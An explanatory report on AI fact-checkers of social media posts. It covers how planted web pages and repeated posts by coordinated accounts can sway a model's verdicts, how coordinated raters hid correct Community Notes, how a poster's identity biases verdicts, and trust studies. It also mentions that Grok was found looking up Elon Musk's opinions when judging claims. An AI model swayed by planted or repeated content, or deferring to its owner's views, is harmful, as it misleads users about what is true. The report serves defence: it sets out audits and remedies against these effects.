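Planted pages might also influence a model through its training data, but the evidence is weaker. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release holds roughly 2 billion pages, and nobody knows how many of the Pravda pages developers kept for training. DFRLab got an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, to complete a false story from the Russian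 broadcaster RT almost word for word. It couldn't do the same with a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Even if a model can reproduce an article, it may not rate the article's claims as true when it checks a post.

### Badges, crowds and distrusted messengers

A verification badge is poor evidence that a claim is true. ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center looked at more than 200 debunked claims from the first month of the Israel-Hamas war in 2023. They found that verified accounts had spread these claims in 2,000 posts, which drew half a billion views in total. A checker that trusted the badge would have overrated the credibility of those posts, but no experiment has shown that current checkers make this mistake.

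Networks of accounts that repeat a message are also common. A campaign on X that was probably linked to Doppelgänger published 1,366 posts from 1,366 different accounts in June 2024, according to Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices*. A checker that counts accounts could mistake these for 1,366 independent sources. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists one campaign with 110 YouTube channels that targeted Colombia's presidential election.

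It is uncertain whether such repetition changes verdicts. Schuster and colleagues found that it outweighed models' preference for government sources, but most of the models that Kawada and Kellis tested gave exact repetitions much less weight than their formula predicted. Models in the first study chose between two invented facts, while those in the second answered problems they could try to solve themselves, so a model may be easier to sway by repetition when it has no knowledge of its own.

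Using a distrusted person to discredit a true claim is the least tested method. In AlDahoul and Zaki's experiment, even a record of two false posts raised commercial models' ratings of falsehood by no more than 7 points out of 100. That increase would seldom reverse the verdict on a well-supported claim, though it could change the verdict on a borderline one. A deliberate attempt would also be hard to recognise, because unreliable accounts often post true claims without intending to discredit them.

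### Hiding a correct note

An adversary can also protect a favored claimant by manipulating the ratings on Community Notes. Indicator found five accounts that appear to have done this for the Conservative Party during the 2024 UK election. The five accounts targeted notes on 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservatives, and rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful. They also wrote notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

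An unusually high share of the targeted notes later lost their Helpful status. Indicator could not identify the organiser, and it acknowledges that the group's objections were sometimes correct. Other Conservative supporters may have rejected the same notes independently, so the five accounts may not have caused all of the losses.

A simple calculation shows how five accounts could matter. Suppose a note's ratings average 0.65, the general mean is 0.20, and neither generosity nor viewpoint explains any of the ratings. Ignoring the small constant in the bridging formula, the note's intercept is 0.45, which is above the 0.40 threshold. Now add five Not Helpful ratings:

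| Earlier ratings | New average | New intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.32 | Hidden |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.43 | Displayed |

In practice the algorithm would attribute some of the hostile ratings to harshness or viewpoint, which would reduce their effect.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger attacks by running X's published code on simulated ratings. Each simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters secretly marked down helpful notes that leaned one way and rated everything else honestly. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, they hid every helpful note they targeted and left the other notes almost unaffected. Between 5% and 19% of raters were enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

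X has a filter that removes raters who disagree with the final outcome too often. It fails against a large enough group of dishonest raters because the group changes the outcome, which makes its members appear accurate. Even without dishonest raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40% of helpful notes in the mildest conditions.

Attackers' influence on a note depends on their share of that note's ratings. The British operation used far fewer than 58,000 accounts, which would be about 5 percent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data, but it concentrated them on 84 posts. Truong and colleagues spread their dishonest raters at random across all the notes, so the 5 percent figure doesn't show that the British operation was too small to succeed.

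### How far human raters protect readers

Li and colleagues list four risks of having models write notes and people judge them. Each could help an outside attacker, though none is specifically about attackers.

A model that learns to maximise helpfulness ratings may write polished notes that convince raters but are inaccurate. Adversaries could make this worse by planting sources. R Street found that every AI-written note in its data included at least one link, and that raters gave good sources as a reason in 59.2% of the Helpful ratings on such notes. X's entry test checks whether a new writer's links work, but a working link to a fake news site would also pass that check.

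Raters have more notes than they can review. R Street found that 71.5% of AI-written notes were still waiting for more ratings. It classed 7,040 notes as under-reviewed rather than blocked because the two camps disagreed. Notes with few ratings are also the easiest for a small hostile group to hide.

Li and colleagues worry that AI-written notes will converge on a bland, inoffensive style. An adversary would benefit more from uniform research habits than from uniform style. Because X's own accounts write most Helpful notes, a page that fooled their models could affect many notes at once. This is plausible, but there is no documented case.

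**Discouraged human writers.** If people stop writing notes because models write so many, fewer of them will be looking at the sources independently.

In their research agenda, Li and colleagues want platforms to guard against attackers by verifying that each rating account belongs to a different person, limiting the influence of any one account and detecting coordination. They say Community Notes systems already use some of these measures.

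The bridging rule publishes a note only when both camps support it, so a determined minority can block a true note but should find it harder to get a false one published. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, dishonest raters barely changed the share of unhelpful notes that got published. However, those raters only marked good notes down, so the simulations didn't test attempts to promote bad ones. The rule also can't stop a false note that both camps find convincing, such as one on a nonpolitical subject that cites a well-made fake page.

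Reply bots don't have even this protection, so users could correct Grok's answers about Edward Crabtree only afterwards.

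## Ways to reduce the effect and what each costs

If tests show an unjustified attribution effect, a builder can change what the model receives, how it is prompted for a verdict, or the model itself. The input is a sensible place to start because changes to it take little effort and work with any model, including commercial models with closed weights.

### Hiding the claimant

The simplest remedy is to delete the poster's name, picture, badge, biography and follower count before the model judges the post. If the model receives identical input for two claimants, its verdicts can differ only through sampling noise, but making the inputs identical is difficult.

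The post itself may reveal its author. Chalehchaleh and colleagues dropped 489 (5.6%) of 8,732 LIAR statements from individual speakers because the statement or job title was too revealing or because they could find no gender-neutral title. Ordinary posts, with photographs and local references, probably reveal more. Searching for an exact quotation also tends to return articles that name the speaker, so the builder has to search for the substance of the claim and mask the poster's name in the results.

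Masking can remove names that the checker has to verify as part of the claim. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two models did not confirm a true claim about two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. One model's stated reason was that the supplied passages didn't name the men. The filter should therefore remove details about the poster but keep the names of the people the post is about. Masking doesn't work when the poster is also the subject, as when a senator posts about her own vote.

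Hiding the claimant's identity also removes legitimate evidence, such as an election clerk's access to the ballots, and it can make a parody look like a false claim. If the model can still name the author of a redacted post, the filter has missed identifying details. A sharp rise in "can't tell" verdicts suggests that the filter has removed too much.

### Judging the claim first and the speaker second

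A two-step design keeps the benefits of blinding while still taking the speaker's knowledge into account. The model first judges the claim without any information about the claimant. In a separate step, the system adds documented facts about the speaker and records how much they change the verdict. If a post's meaning depends on who wrote it, a model first needs to read the post and profile and rewrite the claim so that a stranger could check it.

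Suppose a post reads "We threw out 4,000 mail ballots last night." What it asserts depends on the account:

| Account | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Marlow County election clerk | Marlow County election staff discarded 4,000 mail ballots on Monday night |
| Print shop | The shop discarded 4,000 misprinted ballot forms on Monday night |
| Parody account | None, so the checker gives no verdict |

Suppose an anonymous user posts that Marlow election staff threw out 4,000 mail ballots on Monday night. After rewriting, the post makes the same claim as the clerk's, so both get the same blind judgment. A search finds no record of discarded ballots, and the model puts the probability that the claim is true at 0.10, or odds of 1:9.

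In the speaker step, the platform confirms that the first account belongs to the clerk, who handles the ballots and would face consequences for admitting the loss. If the builder judges that a clerk is 30 times more likely to post this claim when it is true than when it is false, the odds rise from 1:9 to 30:9, a probability of 0.77. The anonymous account has no documented fact in its favor, so its claim stays at 0.10. Later the county publishes a count that would be 100 times more likely if the claim were false than if it were true. The probability of the clerk's claim falls to 0.03 and that of the anonymous one to 0.001, so the gap nearly disappears, as it should.

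At 0.77 the checker shouldn't call the claim true. It can write that the clerk has reported the loss and that no published record confirms it. The clerk's statement is also evidence for the anonymous post. If the blind search has already returned a news story about that statement, the checker must not count the statement twice.

No published study appears to have tested this design on social media posts. Its advantage is that it separates judgments that a single prompt mixes together, much as Loi recommends, and records each one. For example, DeepSeek Reasoner's drop from 85 to 0 on the Taiwan statement would appear as a large change in the speaker step with no permitted fact to support it.

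Prejudice can still enter through the rewriting if the model reads vague posts more harshly for some accounts. It can also enter through the weights in the speaker step. A tester can check the rewriting by having the model rewrite the same posts under swapped profiles and comparing the results. To address prejudice in the weights, the builder can fix them in advance, let ordinary code do the arithmetic, and count the changes for each group of claimants.

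### Telling the model to ignore or weigh the source

An instruction to ignore who made a claim is easy to add, but it can make a model less accurate. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added debiasing prompts from earlier research to two small Qwen3 models. On questions with no misleading cue, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 66% to 41%, and the smaller model's fell by 6 points. Each question had two options, so 41% is worse than guessing, and the prompt may have stopped the larger model from answering in a usable form. The prompts also lowered accuracy when an expert endorsed the wrong answer.

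Wang and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good answers. During training, a line such as "90% of people choose X" pointed to the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, so following it gained the model nothing. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model look good at first:

| Accuracy on 246 validation questions | Before training | After training |
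|---|---|---|
| No cue | 66% | 81% |
| Expert endorses the right answer | 70% | 89% |
| Expert endorses the wrong answer | 61% | 74% |

The model had trained only on majority opinions, yet it did better when experts were wrong. But the gap between the last two rows grew from 9 to 15 points, so much of the gain seems to come from answering better in general. More encouragingly, the share of choices that stayed the same after a wrong endorsement rose from 55% to 67%. The training data also rest on the assumption that a cue carries no information, but in fact-checking a good source does carry information.

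Asking the model to weigh the source is safer. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* gave 13 models numerical answers attributed to 132 news outlets. Without special instructions, the size of a model's revision correlated only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Asking the model to rate the outlet's reliability beforehand raised the correlation with reliability to 0.09. The ratings were moderately accurate (0.41), and the revisions followed them only in part (0.46), so the models fell short both in judging the outlets and in using those judgments.

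Another prompt, to combine the prior answer with the new evidence in a Bayesian way, made the models more sensitive to reliability but also made them abandon more correct answers. Asking them to check their original answer first helped them keep correct ones. These gains are too small for an instruction to be the main defence. There is also no published test of xAI's instruction that Grok should not rely on Elon Musk's stated beliefs. Before adopting any such wording, a builder should test it on claims with no account attached, where a loss of accuracy is easy to see.

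### Supplying curated evidence

The Bayes calculation given earlier implies that the claimant's identity should matter less when the evidence is strong. A database of finished fact-checks can provide such evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's six ratings on about 6,100 claims. They scored the answers with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight.

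Standard models given no documents scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Where built-in reasoning raised scores, the average gain was only 0.06, and one Gemini model did slightly worse with it. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but two Gemini models did worse with it and hardly ever cited a page. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, scores rose by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

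The summaries behind that improvement each ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six retrieved for 98% of claims, so the models mostly had to find the answer and copy it. The study is good evidence for keeping a database of repeated claims, but it doesn't show how models would handle new ones. It also can't show whether curated evidence reduces the attribution effect, since every prompt named the claimant. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones may search better.

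Surrounding correct evidence with irrelevant text can make a model less accurate than giving it no evidence. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) added filler from an encyclopedia article about llamas. On one dataset, Qwen2.5 7B judged 62% of claims correctly with no evidence, 82% with the evidence alone, and 52% with the evidence in the middle of a prompt of about 16,000 tokens (word fragments). The accuracy of the larger Qwen3 32B varied much less. A builder should keep the input short and put the evidence near the beginning or end.

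A curated database typically fails by returning a confident verdict based on a fact-check of a similar but different claim. Logging the matched fact-check next to the claim lets a reviewer catch the mismatch.

### Rating the outlets

When retrieved documents disagree, the checker can tell the model how reliable each publisher is. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a dataset called CONFACT to test this. They turned 3,180 checked claims into yes/no questions, searched Google for each, and kept the 611 for which GPT-4 found documents on both sides. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287. The researchers took most outlet ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and used them at three points in the process:

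| Method, on the 611 claims | Llama-3.1 accuracy | Llama-3.1 F1 | Mistral accuracy | Mistral F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 71.4% | 66.1 | 77.6% | 70.8 |
| Remove low-rated outlets | 71.5% | 66.3 | 77.7% | 71.0 |
| Rank passages partly by rating | 67.8% | 62.8 | 75.1% | 67.8 |
| Describe each outlet beside its passage | 73.2% | 68.0 | 79.9% | 73.1 |

Describing the outlets at the answer stage worked best, and using a credibility score to rank passages made both models worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a single score loses detail, that reliable outlets don't always publish the most relevant passage, and that filtering can remove evidence the model needs for comparison.

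The gains are modest. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point F1 improvement for Llama, but the like-for-like comparison above shows about two points. F1 is a fairer measure than accuracy here because the correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions. A checker that always said "no" would be right 79.5% of the time, nearly matching the best accuracy in the table.

Most social media accounts and many county websites have no outlet rating, and using a model to generate the missing ratings brought no clear benefit. Tying each rating to a web domain would help prevent an imitation site, like the one that copied The Daily Aus, from being given the real outlet's rating. If verdicts on settled claims change when a tester swaps only the outlet ratings, the model is giving the ratings too much weight.

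### Merging repeated claims

Repetition needs a separate correction because it can outweigh a model's preference for reliable sources. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it did not fully restore the original order of preference.

They then trained Gemma-3 4B against a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy saw two conflicting tables once each. The version in training also saw prompts in which one table appeared twice, and had to give the same probabilities as the frozen copy had given without the repeat. The training minimised

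0.2 × (difference without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference with repetition)

where each difference measures how far the two versions' answer probabilities diverge. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second removes the influence of the extra copy. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source faced an unattributed table, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The result covers one small model and invented facts, so it may not carry over to real posts.

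Most builders should start by merging copies of a post before the model sees them. The system keeps one version of the text and lists the accounts that posted it. In the earlier experiment, this format had much less influence than separate copies. But the system will miss lightly reworded copies, and merging two independent eyewitness reports would discard corroboration. Builders can test the correction by giving the checker one, two and then ten copies of the same post.

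### Swapping identities

A builder can also check for claimant effects on live posts. The checker runs on each claim several times, for example with no account named, with the real account and with three invented ones. It publishes the verdict if all the runs agree and otherwise sends the claim to a person to decide.

Sending claims with inconsistent labels to reviewers would mainly take up the reviewers' time. When Chalehchaleh and colleagues compared male, female and neutral versions of the speaker's job title, the most stable model gave inconsistent labels on 9.8% of statements and the least stable on 35.1%. Grok and Perplexity together received about 6,900 fact-checking requests a day during the period Renault and colleagues studied. If the same rates applied to those requests, reviewers would receive between about 680 and 2,400 claims a day. At the 2% rate that AlDahoul and Zaki found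 for jobs in OLMo-2 32B, they would receive about 140.

Some disagreements are only sampling noise, but a verdict that changes on a rerun is too fragile to publish anyway.

Reviewers should see the claim without the poster's name, or they may bring in the bias the check is meant to catch. Reviewers also make mistakes. When Ge and colleagues gave four language-technology researchers a sample of 20 claims with conflicting documents, the researchers were right only about half the time, with or without outlet ratings. A reply bot can't wait for a reviewer, so it would have to say that it can't settle the claim. The check also misses any error that all the versions share, such as one based on a famous quotation whose author the model recognises. If reviewers almost never change the flagged verdicts, the check is probably flagging mostly noise.

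### Removing an authority direction

A developer with access to a model's internals can try to remove its deference to official-sounding sources. Kumar and Chopra tried this with the deletion method they used to compare sources and users. They derived an "authority direction" from verified-source endorsements of both right and wrong answers, then removed any overlap with the model's general assistant persona. The table shows the share of wrong endorsements each model followed on trivia and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

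| Model | Trivia, before → after | PIQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% |

Qwen3.5 nearly stopped following wrong sources, but OLMo-3.1 still followed most of them and Gemma-4 hardly changed. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) adds some support from medical questions, where subtracting the difference between high- and low-authority speakers brought accuracy back toward normal after a board-certified physician had endorsed a wrong answer.

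Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source. That is a serious gap, because a model that ignored all sources would also do well in this table. They detected no loss of general ability on 300 exam questions and 200 mathematics problems per model, but samples this small could miss losses of 6 to 14 points. For some results they also picked the best of several settings, which tends to make the results look better than they are.

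Direction removal is a research tool for now. It requires open weights and addresses deference to sources, not reactions to a poster's job or party. AlDahoul and Zaki suggest deleting their "status direction" as a next experiment. Anyone who tries direction removal should measure how often a correct source leads the model to fix a wrong answer, before and after, because a drop would mean the model had stopped using good evidence.

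### Model calls per claim

These counts treat a judgment and its searches as one call and leave out one-off training.

| Remedy | Calls per claim | Other main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | |
| Hiding the claimant | 1, or 2 if a model does the redaction | Lost context |
| Two-step design | 3 (rewrite, blind verdict, speaker facts) | Setting the weights |
| Instruction | 1 | Possible loss of accuracy |
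| Curated evidence | 1 | Upkeep of the database |
| Outlet descriptions | 1 | Missing or disputed ratings |
| Outlet descriptions, each passage judged separately | 6 with five passages | Delay |
| Merging copies | 1 | Lost corroboration |
| Swapped identities | 5 | Human review |
| Direction removal | 1 | Open weights |

Extra calls don't guarantee better verdicts. Judging each passage separately and then combining the answers gave Mistral 66.6% accuracy on CONFACT, compared with 79.9% for the single call with outlet descriptions. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, however, three models that argued for, challenged and audited a finding beat a single judge by 6.7 points, using at least three calls.

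A sensible starting point is to merge copies, keep the evidence short and use the two-step design on every claim. The builder can then run identity swaps only for borderline verdicts. If one claim in ten needs the swaps, the average is 3.5 calls per claim.

### A release checklist

No study has established what size of effect should block a release, so the limits below are proposals that a platform can tighten.

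1. **Cues to test.** Vary gender, job, party, nationality, follower count and verification badge, one at a time and in the format the live system uses. For retrieval, vary the publisher's name, the word "verified" and the number of copies. Include a star sign as a harmless edit and a record of false posts as a positive control. If the model doesn't react to the positive control, the test can't clear it.

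2. **Effects that block release.** For cues that shouldn't matter, require the whole 95% interval for the net gap to lie within one percentage point of zero. If 2% of pairs flip, a checker with no real gap needs about 2,100 independent pairs for an 80% chance of passing, and at 5% it needs about 5,200. OLMo-2 32B would pass on jobs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 would fail because its verdicts favored lower-status posters by just over one point. Also block release if the flip rate is more than one point above the rate for the harmless edit. For justified cues, check that the effect shrinks as evidence gets stronger. Report disputed cues separately.

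3. **What to log.** Keep the full input, including images, along with the search queries, retrieved documents, rewritten claim, blind verdict, speaker facts and final verdict. Record the versions of the model and prompt. The model's explanation is no substitute for these: in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's explanations never acknowledged the labels that had swayed its choices.

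4. **When to retest.** Repeat the full test after any change to the model, system prompt, search tool or profile format. An earlier pass doesn't carry over to an update, because AlDahoul and Zaki found different job effects in two models trained from the same base. Run a smaller test every month in case a supplier changes the model without notice, and add new claims each time so that the model can't have memorized them all.

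5. **How a poster can appeal.** Show the poster the rewritten claim, the evidence and any facts about them that affected the verdict. Let them object that they didn't make that claim, that a fact about them is wrong or that better evidence exists. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision should judge the claim without the poster's name, then look at the speaker facts. If the appeal succeeds, the correction should appear wherever the original verdict did. The platform should also track success rates by group, since a high rate for one group may point to wrongful corrections that the release tests missed.

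## What the public makes of the verdicts

The source of a statement partly shapes how readers judge it, as it does models' verdicts. An automated fact-check comes from a model and the company behind it, so the same verdict may persuade someone under one name but not another. Publishing an audit of how claimant identity affects a platform's fact-checker also gives readers a new reason to trust or distrust it.

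### Grok and Perplexity

In addition to counting requests on X, Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 US participants. Fact-checks from language models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Rand, one of the three researchers, adds that trust in Grok is highly polarised, and sees a first sign that different political groups are turning to different AI models to judge what is true.

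Grok's name may matter more here than the politics of its answers. In a study of perceived slant, Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models available in late summer 2025, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, written by one of the study's co-authors. The study used contentious political questions, not fact-checks, so the comparison is loose. Still, Grok's name would probably not divide people if they reacted only to the text.

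### Chatbots with a political lean

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo tested the effect of a bot's political lean without using a famous brand. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot from the same model, GPT-5.1. Each bot searched outlets on its own side and had instructions to reflect that side's principles, but both also had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. Participants saw example outlets for each bot (MSNBC and The Guardian for the left-leaning bot, Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one) but were not told outright that the bots had a political lean.

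In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a 5-point scale. They then discussed four headlines with each bot and rated the headlines again. In the second experiment, another 293 people chose one bot to discuss all eight headlines with. About 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The table shows the average change in trust.

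| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People trusted headlines more when the bots rated them true and less when the bots rated them false, even when the bots were wrong. A mistaken "false" lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct "true" raised it.

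Whether the bot shared the reader's politics made little difference. It had no detectable effect on how far trust in false headlines fell. For true headlines in the first experiment, the effect depended on how far the headline itself was from the reader's politics. With distances measured on a 7-point political scale, each extra point between reader and bot changed the gain in trust by

0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between reader and headline)

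The bot's political distance from the reader makes no difference to trust when the headline is about two points from the reader, but it lowers trust by roughly 0.1 points per step when the headline is four points away. Participants judged the bots' politics only after using them, so an unwelcome answer may have made a bot seem more distant. The comparison that used the political lean each bot was designed to have avoids this problem, and also showed a very small advantage for bots on the reader's side.

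### A warning about bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found a larger effect by attacking the model's neutrality directly. Their 2,144 US participants each held at least one belief that orthodox economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation.

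Before the conversation, a quarter of participants read nothing about bias. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, and half of them also saw a photograph and facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16 to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read the longer warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more.

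The general notice had almost no effect. The estimated loss was 0.03 points, although the margin of error includes a loss of about 17%.

### Why these results differ

The results conflict less than they appear to. Even the longer partisan warning left 72% of the persuasion intact, and He and colleagues did find a small penalty for mismatched bots on some true headlines. With human fact-checkers, too, distrust weakens a correction but does not cancel it. In a study led by Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University, warning labels cut people's sharing of false headlines by about 25% overall and by more than 16% among people who distrusted fact-checkers (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*).

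The remaining difference probably comes from what participants learned about the source. A list of outlets suggests a lean, but DiGiuseppe and Robison warned participants that the lean could distort the answers they were about to read. A visible lean can even make a correction more effective. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) showed 216 Americans fake headlines with warnings from a "Blue" or a "Red" fact-checker. Both kinds of warning worked, and the Blue fact-checker was particularly good at correcting conservatives' belief in pro-liberal falsehoods. A liberal source that rejects a pro-liberal claim is speaking against its own side, which Loi would count as a reason to believe the source.

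The subject may matter too. The study by He and colleagues used recent headlines that a bot could check against sources, while DiGiuseppe and Robison used a model to argue about economic beliefs that people already held. In the tests of models described earlier, a named source also had more influence on opinions than on factual claims. But no experiment has shown people the partisan warning before an ordinary fact-check, so this explanation is untested.

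An AI fact-checker's nationality can also affect how people receive its verdict. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, showed 139 people in Singapore a false health story that either a "U.S.-based" or a "China-based" AI model had marked as fake. Across the two groups, the label lowered the story's credibility by 2.78 points on a 5-point scale, far more than the 0.32-point difference made by the checker's country. How credible people found the checker accounted for about half of the country difference. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts.

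### An AI or a human checker

Two studies differ on which party is more receptive to AI. The University of Colorado's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the US and the UK. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the reputation of the news source.

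*AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) studied 1,209 Republicans who browsed a simulated feed of posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump. AI labels reduced their engagement with false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect. The first study used news from 2020 and 2022 and measured belief and willingness to share. Hegemann's study measured reactions, reposts and comments more recently, and opinions of AI may have changed in between. Hegemann's effects were small. Fact-check labels of all kinds together lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

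Experiments that vary only the stated author are more useful for deciding whether to label AI-written notes. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The effect was 1.04 points smaller when the label named an AI rather than a human as the author. This difference was not statistically significant, although nearly all readers believed the label.

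*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found a much larger loss of persuasiveness when people knew the source was an AI. Debating a chatbot lowered confidence in a conspiracy belief by about 14 percentage points more than the control did when participants thought they were talking to a person, and by about 8 when they knew it was an AI. Rapport may matter more in a conversation about a strongly held belief than in a short policy message, and a note under a post is probably more like the message. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a review of 47 studies of AI in journalism, found mostly null or conditional effects on credibility, though trust fell in several studies.

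### Trust and warranted trust

We can't judge whether these effects are good or bad without knowing whether the verdict was right. Trust in a checker is warranted when it matches the checker's reliability. People can trust too little, as when they reject a correct verdict because Grok wrote it, or too much, as when they accept a wrong one because it sounds confident.

The results from He and colleagues show how much depends on accuracy. Suppose a checker labels a share *a* of true headlines correctly and calls the rest false, and people react as they did in the first experiment. The average change in trust in a true headline is then

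0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*)

Trust rises by 0.74 points when the checker is 90% accurate but by only 0.36 when it is 70% accurate, and below about 51% the checker does more harm than good. The bots in the experiment labelled 80 to 91% of true headlines correctly, helped by professional fact-checks. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), which He and colleagues cite, found that an early ChatGPT labelled only 15% correctly. Its checks lowered belief in true headlines it had mislabelled and raised belief in false ones when it was unsure. Current models are far better, but readers would still follow their mistakes.

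People seem to be poor at recognising bad answers, a skill that might otherwise protect them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated their trust in chatbot answers before learning whether the answers were correct. They trusted correct answers slightly more, with a standardised difference of 0.084. If trust ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen correct answer would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

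Presentation can raise trust without making it more warranted. In the same study, labels showing the model's confidence or its sources earned the most trust, though the differences were small and largely disappeared once participants knew which answers were right. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 291 US adults in which trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered a favourable stereotype of machines. A builder could therefore increase trust in a checker by making it look more mechanical, without making it more accurate.

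### If users learned that the claimant matters

No published experiment appears to have measured how much people trust a fact-checker after being told that its verdicts vary with who made the claim. The nearest evidence comes from *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), in which people who said they knew more about language models' biases trusted the models less. That knowledge may not have caused the distrust, since people who are already sceptical may read more about bias.

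*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) comes closer to the experience of unequal treatment by having some participants speak to an AI system through software that changed their voice. Several noticed that the AI treated different voices differently, and one thought it took the issue more seriously when the voice was male. In one comparison, people with a converted voice reported much lower trust than a group without one (1.33 against 3.44), but they reported higher trust when the AI's responses were benign (3.51 against 3.06). First-hand experience doesn't always reduce trust, and its effect may depend on what happens in the conversation.

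DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment is the best basis for a forecast. For Republicans, an audit showing that a checker is less likely to accept a claim when a Republican posts it than when a Democrat does would resemble the partisan warning, so it might reduce the checker's influence on them by about a quarter. An audit showing that 2% of verdicts change with the poster's job, equally often in each direction, is more like the general notice and might reduce the checker's influence only a little. Both estimates are guesses, because being personally at a disadvantage could feel worse than hearing about skewed training data. Democrats could also come to trust the checker more after the first audit, although it would have given them no reason to think its verdicts more accurate.

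The wording of an audit therefore matters, because a platform that reports only that "verdicts depend on who posts" would invite readers to assume the worst, even when the effect may be justified, as when a model gives weight to an election clerk's access to the ballots. The platform should also report which claimants the effect helps, how large it is and whether the platform's policy permits it.

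### What to disclose

Hiding a claimant effect is also risky, because anyone can show a public bot the same claim under two names. Users, for example, discovered that Grok was looking up Elon Musk's opinions. A partisan critic who found a claimant effect before the platform disclosed it would probably describe it in much the same terms as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning. No one has measured whether trust falls less when the platform announces the problem itself.

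Publishing audits could also help users trust a fact-checking system even when they disagree with its verdicts. Moderation professionals interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that users may accept rules they dislike if they think the process behind them is fair. Martel told Glauser that checking systems should be transparent and continually audited, and that this isn't happening. These are informed opinions, not measured effects. Published audits also put pressure on platforms to fix the problems they reveal, which helps even people who never read them.

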